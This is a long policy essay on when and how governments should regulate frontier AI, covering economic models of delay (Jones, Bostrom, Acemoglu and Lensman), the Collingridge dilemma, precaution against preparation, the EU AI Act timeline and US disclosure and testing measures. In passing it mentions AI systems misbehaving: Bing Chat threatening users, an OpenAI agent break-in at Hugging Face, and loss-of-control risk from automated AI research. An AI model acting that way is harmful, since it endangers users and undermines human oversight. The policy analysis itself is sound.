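| What the government does | Chance of a timely warning | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Acts now | Makes no difference | 10 |
| Waits | 0.95 | 5.95 |
| Waits | 0.8 | 20.8 |
| Prepares, raising the chance from 0.8 | 0.95 | 6.95 |
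| Prepares, raising the chance from 0.8 | 0.85 | 16.85 |

If preparation raises the chance from 0.8 to 0.85, it is better than simply waiting but worse than acting now. It has to raise the chance above about 0.92 to beat acting now, so reaching 0.95 would be enough. A government therefore needs some evidence that its preparations work, for instance from a drill, before it can rely on them as a reason not to restrict AI.

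The break-even point also depends on how likely the danger is, so two people who agree on the chance of a timely warning can still disagree about whether to wait. For someone who puts the danger at 1%, waiting is no worse than acting now, even if a warning would never come in time. At 50%, waiting makes sense only if the chance of a timely warning is above 99%.

Faster progress lowers *q* because it shortens the gap between the warning and the harm, while legislators take as long as before to respond. Suppose the gap averages ten years, and the harm, if it hasn't happened yet, is equally likely to strike in any month. A government that needs six months to respond will be in time with probability *e*<sup>−0.5/10</sup>, or 0.95. If progress doubles in speed, the average gap falls to five years and the probability to 0.905. The expected loss from waiting rises from 5.8 to 10.4, just enough to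 make acting now the better choice. Halving the response time to three months would bring the probability back to 0.95. But six months is fast for a government. If the response takes three years, slightly less than the EU AI Act took, the probability of being in time is only 0.74 even at the slower pace of progress.

The example favors early action by assuming that the restriction works perfectly. Suppose a rule written now, before anyone knows what the danger looks like, has a 10% chance of failing to prevent the catastrophe. Acting now then costs 10 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 20, almost as much as waiting at *q* = 0.8. With a 20% chance of failure, it costs 30, and waiting is better. But both figures apply only if the government stops watching for warnings after it passes the rule. If it keeps watching, and can repair the rule at a further cost of 10 when a warning comes in time, the cost of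 the rule with a 10% chance of failure falls from 20 to about 12.

Early rules may also cost more than late ones, because legislators who cannot yet tell which models are dangerous have to restrict more of them. At *q* = 0.8, waiting becomes the better choice only if the early rule costs more than 20.8, about twice as much as the late one. False alarms would raise the cost of waiting, by 3 if a third of harmless cases also led to a restriction. And if the government could recover half the cost of an early rule by repealing it once the models had proved harmless, acting now would cost 5.5 on average, which is less than waiting costs even at *q* = 0.95.

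### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In the example, a warning comes with some fixed probability whatever the government does. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where people have to go ahead with a project to find out what it does. A company that wants to know whether there is oil off the coast of California has to drill a well. If developing something is the only way to learn about it, the case for some development now is stronger. But how much development is justified depends on how quickly the information arrives. The company may learn most of what it needs to know from one exploratory well.

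Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that many sectors can adopt and whose risks society learns about over time. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. They also find that if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical growth is a reason to adopt more slowly. Under that assumption, a technology that is twice as productive is also twice as harmful if something goes wrong, so there is more to gain from learning about the risks first. This result conflicts with the common view that a country should hurry to adopt AI because it is improving quickly.

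Unregulated companies that do not bear all the damage make the wrong choices about adoption. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* finds that applying the same rule to every sector helps but generally does not solve the problem. According to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*, Acemoglu and Lensman think a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on particular sectors might work best.

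Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that if regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI, delay postpones the evidence along with the benefits, and the best policy is usually to adopt AI faster. The case for faster adoption is stronger if people can later stop using AI. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without releasing AI on the market.

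Gans is convincing about those harms, because a laboratory test can't easily show what a chatbot does to a school system over five years. But learning by use can be slow. In an article for Business & Finance, he gives the example of Thomas Midgley, who invented leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. Governments banned both, but only after decades of lead poisoning and damage to the ozone layer.

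Learning by use also works only if the harm is small enough for people to observe it and respond. Some evidence about loss of control can come from testing instead. OpenAI learned something important about its agents from the Hugging Face break-in without selling them. It still had to build them, so this kind of learning depends on development but not on widespread use. That supports continued testing with safeguards more than rapid release.

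Both models concern how fast people adopt AI. Neither is designed to assess the danger from AI systems used only in-house, and limiting adoption would do little to reduce that danger. Both also leave out rival countries, which might adopt AI faster while a cautious government was still learning.

### Economic growth against the risk of extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long society should keep using AI if it makes people richer every year but might also kill everyone. In his model, the danger is the same in each year of use, and a planner chooses when to stop.

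The planner compares the benefit of one more year with its risk. Continuing is worthwhile as long as *g* > *δv*, where *g* is the growth rate, *δ* is the annual risk of extinction and *v* is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. People value extra consumption less as they get richer, so *v* rises over time until *δv* reaches *g* and the planner stops.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In an illustrative case, growth is 10% a year, the extinction risk is 1% a year and *v* starts at 6. The planner stops when *v* reaches 10. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, so that each doubling adds the same amount of well-being, this takes 40 years. By then people are 55 times as rich, but there has been a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If the value of extra consumption is inversely proportional to the square of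 consumption, rather than to consumption itself, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, neither planner ever starts.

Economists disagree about which curve is right, and nobody knows the annual risk, so the model cannot give a date for stopping. It does show that expecting enormous economic growth is not enough to justify a large risk of extinction. One would also have to believe that being 55 times as rich is much better than being 10 times as rich.

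This conclusion changes if AI also reduces death rates. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that Jones finds the planner will then accept a much greater total risk. In that case the planner is risking lives to save lives, and an extra year of life does not lose its value the way extra consumption does.

The risk in Jones's model never changes, so a pause in the model cannot make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *The AI Dilemma* so that pausing or investment can improve safety. The code first missed some cases in which a pause was the best choice, because it settled on the best option nearby instead of the best overall. Houlden posted a correction in August 2025. Jones's slides for *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025) list a paper on how much society should spend to reduce the risk.

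### Bostrom's account of the cost of delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He considers only people who are alive now. In his simplest model they have 40 years left on average. If AI cured ageing and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. When *x* is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching it at once raises their life expectancy if

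(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%.

That compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. Another year of waiting is worthwhile if the research saves more expected years of life than ordinary deaths cost. With an initial risk *p*<sub>0</sub>, a rate *r* at which research reduces it, and annual death rates of *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> after it, the best delay is

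*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

or zero if this is negative. Some of his results are below.

| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
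| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when research moves at a moderate pace. They are short when it is fast, because the risk soon falls, and often when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. The risk at launch can still be high. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the planner launches after eight months, when there is still about a 19% chance that everyone dies.

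The model's results depend heavily on how much people discount the future and on the assumption that AI would give them 1,400 years of life. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting the future by 3% a year raises the best delay from zero to 29 years, because centuries of extra life count for less. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the greatest acceptable risk in the simple model would fall from 97% to 33%. In the timing formula, with an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the same change lengthens the best delay from eight months to almost 11 years. The case for haste therefore depends on AI curing ageing, not just on AI being very useful.

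Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest soon after developers have a system they could deploy, because researchers can then study that system directly. In his scenarios, the best pause at that point usually lasts between a few months and a few years, and it can be worth reaching that point sooner in order to pause there. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can learn most of what they need from today's models, there is much less reason to build more dangerous ones quickly.

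Bostrom then adds safety tests. Waiting has option value again, because the planner now chooses a policy that responds to evidence instead of a fixed date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait by a year and a half and reduces the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average wait by two years because good results let the planner go ahead early, though the average risk rises slightly. He warns that tests are worth little unless the people in charge let the results change their decision.

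Bostrom's largest omission, which is deliberate, is future generations. He had argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be right for their sake if they made extinction less likely. He mentions a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the risk of launching AI against the risk that humanity dies out from other causes while it waits. Assuming the same 20% starting risk from AI and 10% yearly reduction, and a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes (an invented figure), a planner who cared only about humanity's survival would wait about 29 years, compared with eight months for Bostrom's planner.

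In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation assumed away almost every moral and practical problem, and that people would quote it as a case for acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not, all things considered, endorse a view that counts only existing people, but that it could be part of a better view. His model implies that older people should want an earlier launch, other things being equal, because they have less time to wait. Häggström, who is 58, worries in *Full speed ahead* that AI will kill him before he is 65, and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent. Other things are not equal in his case, because he thinks the present danger is very high.

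Bostrom does not claim that his results support any particular policy. He worries that a pause could come too early, seem pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. A short moratorium could also become permanent if the people in charge kept extending it, making it the kind of irreversible policy Pindyck describes. Bostrom finds it more attractive for the leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates the present lead at a few months, so a developer that needed to pause for more than a year would have to persuade its rivals to join.

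## Regulating in advance, in response to harm, or by preparation

An economist can calculate when a government should act if the probability of the danger and the chance of a timely warning are known. Legislators have neither number, so they argue about how much evidence a rule needs. Some would wait until AI has caused harm that existing law can't deal with, and others would restrict it before then. A third group would leave development mostly alone for now while building the agencies and expertise that a later restriction would need.

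### Why rules come too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of the University of Aston described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, a government can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are obvious, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol became entrenched this way over decades, but control over an open-weight model can disappear on the day the developer publishes the weights.

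Collingridge's remedy was trial and error in small steps, with many decision-makers and designs that are easy to change. This approach fits frontier AI poorly because a handful of companies make the decisions and a new model can be a large step.

Lawyers have a related complaint, that technology changes faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can change the law. They call this the pacing problem, a term unrelated to pacing as a way of slowing AI down. A parliament that could pass a law in a week would escape the problem but might still not know what to write. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, add that institutions are slow to believe in exponential growth. For over a decade the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would level off, but the industry kept growing by about 25% a year, enough to multiply its size by nine in ten years.

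The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Officials may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Collingridge expected knowledge of a technology to come with use, but some knowledge about AI may not, because companies hold much of the evidence and can keep it from the public, as Anthropic did with most of the evidence METR found informative in November.

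### Waiting for harm

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer on technology policy, argues for permissionless innovation, which lets developers build and release what they like within existing law. The government's role is to enforce that law and help companies agree on voluntary standards. Thierer says that new technologies have usually made people better off, and that officials have usually been bad at predicting which ones would not. If the same is true of AI, a rule written before any harm appears will probably block something useful and miss the real problem. He therefore places the burden of proof on whoever wants the rule.

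Broughel, in *Rules for Robots* (2023), applies a similar test to proposals for a federal AI agency, licences for advanced models and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. He complains that their supporters often explain neither the problem nor the remedy in enough detail for anyone to judge them. He calls this "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, a phrase he takes from William Reilly, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. But he thinks existential risks may need more aggressive solutions than everyday ones, and he lists regulators falling behind the technology as one of the risks of AI.

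Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, have some sympathy with this view. They think that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned dirtier fuels instead. But hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons, and if AI became as important to armies as nuclear fission, no government would leave it unregulated. They conclude that people who want no new rules for AI usually doubt, at least tacitly, that AI will become that powerful.

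Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that he saw an 80–90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years. He still thought most proposals for regulation were premature. He argued that nobody yet knew whether AI companies would end up more like utilities or more like Standard Oil, and that regulation "invites path dependency", so a government that guesses wrong may be stuck with its guess. For example, a government that fears rogue AI might impose duties that only large companies can afford. If the real danger turns out to be the power of those companies, the government will have driven out the open-weight developers who might have kept them in check. Ball admitted that open-weight models might instead prove to be terrible, which he saw as another reason to learn more before regulating.

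Ball allowed exceptions for small, cheap measures and for dangers that markets handle badly. He opposed California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, a year later, because the new "reasoning" models had impressed him. In government he worked on rules requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers and orders. A criminal could evade a screen that starts at 50 nucleotides by ordering pieces of 49 and joining them, so Ball proposed adding more imperfect layers, such as intelligence work and monitoring for outbreaks. He also thought that governments are best placed to deal with very unlikely catastrophes, which insurance and liability may not address efficiently. Someone who thinks that the main risks of AI are unlikely catastrophes could therefore accept Ball's principles and still want a good deal of regulation.

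A lack of rules can also become permanent. Ball himself worries about the prospect of an AI company worth $50 trillion, which could resist regulation far better than today's companies can. Congress can even prolong a lack of rules by statute. A June 2025 budget bill would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock doubt that Congress would have reversed such a ban, since only 27 of its bills became law in 2023.

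### Restricting AI before it causes harm

The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the developer. In its strictest form, nobody may do anything that might endanger public health or safety until they have shown that it is safe. Under the much weaker form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under the EU's version, regulators weigh the drawbacks of regulating against those of failing to regulate.

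Some scholars defend strict precaution by arguing that extinction would be an infinite loss, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so restricting it could also carry a small probability of infinite loss. The argument then favours neither restricting AI nor allowing it. They add that AI research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. These are good objections to strict precaution, but they don't apply to the Rio version, which requires only cost-effective measures.

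Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give a different argument for early action. They think the available evidence systematically understates some harms, so a government that insists on strong evidence will neglect them. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company patched the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can readily spot a model's openly prejudiced statements, but not the subtler associations that remain after developers have trained those statements away. And most academic computer scientists have at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them.

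A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues note that those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. At 95% confidence, nine successes in nine attempts rule out only failure rates above about 28%. To rule out a 1% chance of catastrophe per release at the same confidence, AI companies would need about 300 releases without a catastrophe, assuming that each release carried the same risk. Later models may well be more dangerous than earlier ones, which makes a clean record even weaker evidence of safety.

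Casper and colleagues also describe how industries delayed action on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change by demanding more evidence. They quote three statements without naming the speakers and ask readers to guess which are about AI. One comes from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047. The statements sound alike, but by 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and nobody had comparable evidence of catastrophic harm from AI in 2024. This history is a good reason to distrust companies that ask for more proof, but it isn't evidence that AI will cause such harm.

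Casper and colleagues ask governments for less than strict precaution. They argue that ignorance is a reason to adopt rules that help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 goals of this kind. They mainly criticize *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), which asked for strong evidence before "highly committal policy". They point out that the article did not disclose five of its 17 authors' ties to for-profit companies. Yet the article also recommended a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, without giving regulators any particular role. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether governments should make companies provide the evidence.

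### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock call their strategy radical optionality. They assume a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. They also assume that nobody can yet tell what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Finally, they assume that its military uses mean it will inevitably need some government oversight, and that the capacity for oversight takes years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid overregulating for now but start building that capacity at once. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about lead times, because if governments could build the capacity quickly, the uncertainty would support waiting, as Ball recommends.

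Under their plan, developers would report sensitive information to the government in confidence and publish the rest, and auditors would check that developers followed their own safety policies. Employees who reported a serious danger would have legal protection even if nobody had broken a law. Governments would test models, set voluntary standards for protecting model weights, and hire more experts than they currently need. They might also keep a reserve corps from industry to call on in an emergency. Where governments do write rules, Winter and Bullock suggest if-then rules and definitions that an agency can update.

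Winter and Bullock use the word "radical" to describe the effort they want from governments, which would spend almost unlimited money and political capital because even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify taking it. But if the stakes justify almost any expense, they might also justify some loss of innovation. Winter and Bullock treat innovation differently because it might avert disasters and because new technologies have typically done more good than harm. Someone less confident that AI will follow that pattern could accept all four of their assumptions and still want restrictions now.

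They claim that their measures would have a "negligible impact on innovation", although Winter and Bullock, in announcing the essay, promised only to avoid "significant costs". Their best example is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months, and none of them objected to the basic idea. The claim is weaker for audits, which they admit are more burdensome. Amodei's complaint about unimportant requirements in Anthropic's own safety policy shows that the burden depends heavily on how the measures are designed.

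Libertarians object that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures are mostly for gathering information and building expertise, and they want elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They worry more that a government might turn its powers against its opponents. They think the Department of War did something like this when it used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore left broader emergency powers out of their proposals. This protects companies from abuse, but it also makes their programme weakest against a sudden loss of control, when a government would need to act within days.

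### The Institute for Progress programme

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published the most detailed preparatory programme so far. It was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to pace automated AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks, but they are sure that their preferred form of it will be impossible without preparation now.

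Under that conditional form, experts would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company's research crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as serving customers, building new applications, making AI safer or making society more resilient. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today, but the aim is to avoid daily jumps as large as Claude Mythos.

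Because they are uncertain, Fist and colleagues recommend only measures that meet five criteria. A measure should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and it should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. It should impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears. It should not put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and it should not create a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

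Several of the 23 recommendations would expand the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. The institute wants Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, enough to buy at most 28 large AI computing systems at the report's price of over $3 million each. An earlier institute proposal paired that budget with a staff of 184. CAISI would place some staff inside frontier companies and have direct access to a senior official in the White House or cabinet. The institute considers this autonomy more important than the centre's size.

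CAISI would also write guidelines for a period of very rapid progress. These would state what level of risk from automated research is unacceptable, how much human oversight the research needs, and how companies could move resources out of it and stay in business. A consortium of government and industry would develop ways to verify what other companies and countries are doing with their AI chips. By some optimistic estimates, barely 50 people in the world work on this kind of verification. The consortium would fund technical teams, give them hardware to test and break, and run a contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements without getting caught. The institute warns that without better verification, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", since governments might have to shut down whole data centres to enforce a limit.

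The institute recommends that the American and Chinese governments use their new AI dialogue to draft common guidelines and discuss which verification methods each side would accept. But it also wants much tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment for China, to lengthen the American lead and give the United States more leverage. A measure that is low-regret for one country may not be for another, and Chinese officials might see those controls as a reason not to cooperate.

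The institute also does not ask anyone to bind themselves to the programme's guidelines, and a breach would only prompt officials to consider moving resources. It sees the main value in the planning exercise itself. The planning is useful, but a full if-then rule commits somebody to act when the condition is met. When METR reported Anthropic's acceleration in November, a binding threshold could have settled whether it was fast enough to require action, while guidelines like these would have started a discussion.

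### Two laws written in advance

The EU tried to regulate AI early, and every side of the debate can cite the history of its AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 tied most duties to what people use a system for, such as hiring or credit scoring. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can serve almost any use. Negotiators added that chapter after ChatGPT came out, 19 months after the proposal.

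| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | – |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 1 year 7 months |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the Act, with duties for general-purpose models | 2 years 7 months |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 4 years 3 months |
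| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses such as hiring, after a delay of 16 months | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, after a delay of 12 months | 7 years 3 months |

BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the expert report of the same name, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the enforcement powers. The delays at the end of the table come from an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review, it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first group of high-risk duties would have begun.

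Ball could point out that the Commission failed to foresee the most important development in the field, even though it came within two years of the draft. But drafting early saved time. If the Commission had started only when ChatGPT appeared and then worked at the same speed, the Act would have entered into force around March 2026 instead of August 2024. Because a bill was already under negotiation, agreement on the new chapter took only about a year. That supports the case for preparation, although the Commission then had to wait more than two and a half years for the power to enforce the chapter.

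The chapter's main threshold has quickly become outdated. It treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the largest model of 2023 used about five times that much, and that training compute for frontier models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest run of 2026 would use roughly 300 to 600 times the threshold. About 30 public models exceeded it in April 2025, and Kumar and Manning forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. A regulator that planned for a handful of models might have too few staff to supervise that many.

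The EU's AI Office can change the compute threshold. One alternative is to cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which Kumar and Manning expect would capture 14 to 16 new models a year. But a relative threshold can exempt a dangerous model because somebody else has built a bigger one. Compute thresholds can also miss models that use computation more efficiently. Winter and Bullock describe a similar problem with cost thresholds. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. Other parts of the EU law are harder to update. The law regulates models instead of the companies that make them, so it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

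Winter and Bullock's other example of failed foresight is the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. To control home copying of digital music, Congress required dedicated digital recorders to limit copies of copies. The law became mostly obsolete because people soon began to copy music on personal computers, which it did not cover. Winter and Bullock contrast this with the government's hands-off approach to the early internet, which they think has held up better. The example shows that a legislature can regulate the wrong machine, but the law did little lasting damage, so it is better evidence that early rules can be useless than that they are dangerous. Useless rules do harm when legislators believe they have solved the problem and stop paying attention to it.

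### When preparation becomes delay

The preparatory strategy risks the same complacency. Winter and Bullock advise against heavy regulation while uncertainty is profound, but it may remain profound for as long as the technology keeps changing every few months. They accept that preparation may no longer be enough once transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing, yet they name no measurement that officials could use to recognize that point. A company that wanted no regulation could endorse their essay every year and recommend another year of study, the tactic that Casper and colleagues describe.

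Winter and Bullock reply that a treaty against frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so even people who want one should support preparation in the meantime. That argument works only if preparation doesn't compete with the treaty for attention. A legislator who has voted for reporting requirements may feel that Congress has dealt with AI. But Amodei supported disclosure laws first and binding tests later, which shows that people who support modest measures can go on to support stronger ones.

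Politicians can also undo preparation before anyone has used it. The Commerce Department eventually abandoned its reporting rule after President Trump revoked the Biden order on AI, even though the rule was about as light a burden as regulation can impose and the companies had accepted the idea. A preparatory programme that depends on executive orders may end when the president who signed them leaves office.

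Even a programme that survives needs someone to decide when to act. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) concedes that he can't promise everyone will agree on when AI is dangerous enough to regulate. A developer knows its model best but has a financial reason to find it safe. Outside evaluators have less at stake but may not reach a clear conclusion, as METR's review of Anthropic's July models showed.

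A government agency has more authority, but political pressure may keep it from using that authority. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary answers to the president. An independent commission might be little better protected. A reader of Bullock's article pointed out that the Supreme Court had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence on 29 June. A president could ignore a crossed threshold to speed up AI development, or declare that a disfavoured company had crossed one in order to punish it.

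Legislators could reduce both dangers by dividing the decision between an outside evaluator and a named official. The evaluator would determine whether a model had crossed the threshold, and the official would then have, say, 30 days to impose the restriction or publish reasons for refusing. If the official did neither, the restriction would take effect automatically, so delay would no longer be the easiest choice. But a faulty test could lead to a harmless model being restricted, and companies would have a stronger motive to influence the people who write the tests.

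## Regulating AI while development continues

A government can regulate frontier AI lightly or strictly without stopping its development. From mildest to strictest, it can make companies disclose what they do, have outsiders test their models, place evaluators inside the companies, block a release or a training run, and limit how fast capabilities grow. The stricter measures usually depend on the milder ones. Officials have no good grounds for blocking a model that nobody has tested, and they can't tell whether a company is obeying a waiting period unless someone inside the company checks.

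| Measure | What a developer has to do | American example by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety policies and report incidents | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 |
| Testing and audit | Let outsiders test its models and check its claims | Voluntary federal review before release, under the June executive order |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders nearly the access of an employee | Voluntary commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI |
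| Power to block | Obey an order not to train or release a model | Export controls on two Anthropic models in June |
| Limits on pace | Wait, or hold back computing power, before building more capable models | Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait |

Most of the examples that go beyond disclosure are voluntary or were temporary. The EU AI Act is stricter because it also requires developers of the largest models to test them. The five principles Amodei proposed on 30 November follow nearly the same order as the table: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a limit on the pace of the whole frontier. His testing principle includes the power to block a model.

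### Disclosure laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and may not punish employees who warn of a catastrophic danger. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). When Amodei called for stricter rules in June, he recalled supporting both of these disclosure laws and a third, Illinois's SB 315.

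Disclosure rules are easy to enforce, but SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, so a company can comply without doing much if its framework commits it to little. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, a millionth of the value of a trillion-dollar company such as Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that developers will write one document to satisfy the law and another "for real". But any company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less, so the two documents don't prove bad faith. Mowshowitz's broader worry, which is harder to answer, is that he sees no way to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find difficult to game if they wanted to.

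Anthropic had long argued for risk assessments of models that companies release commercially. Amodei's first principle would require an assessment whenever a company begins training a new frontier model or using it in-house. This would cover in-house models used to build their successors, which a review before release would miss. Companies would also disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators.

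Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Amodei says it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. Its terms therefore go further than the state laws, but a company that ignores them faces no legal penalty. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Amodei welcomed the accord but warned that even one company's retreat from its voluntary commitments would put the public at risk.

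### Testing and evaluators inside the companies

Under Amodei's second principle, government agencies or organisations they license would test every frontier model. The tests would cover biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other risks to national security, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). The major developers already test their models before release, and Zvi says third-party testing is now equally normal. If so, a legal duty to test would change little unless a bad result had consequences. The law would also have to specify who chooses the tester, because a testing firm that depends on developers for income has a reason to please them.

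One model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under government supervision. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an equivalent for AI in the summer, and Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. Such a body could hire people who understand the technology, but it would probably get most of them, and much of its money, from the companies it supervised. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) favors a new public agency that would also promote competition and protect data. A broader agency would take longer to create, which is a serious drawback for anyone who expects the danger within two or three years.

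Tests of a finished model show little about how the company made it. In September, Amodei therefore committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

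METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic show how much this access can reveal and how much a company can still keep from the public afterwards. The access helps a regulator only if evaluators may pass on what they learn, and evaluators who work by invitation have to consider whether the company will invite them back. Zvi calls the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI excellent but says neither company has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. A law could settle this by giving evaluators a right of access and making them liable for leaking trade secrets.

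### The charge of regulatory capture

Testing and auditing cost a small company nearly as much as they cost a large one. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. In *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, he argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially when they sell a single family of models. He says the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

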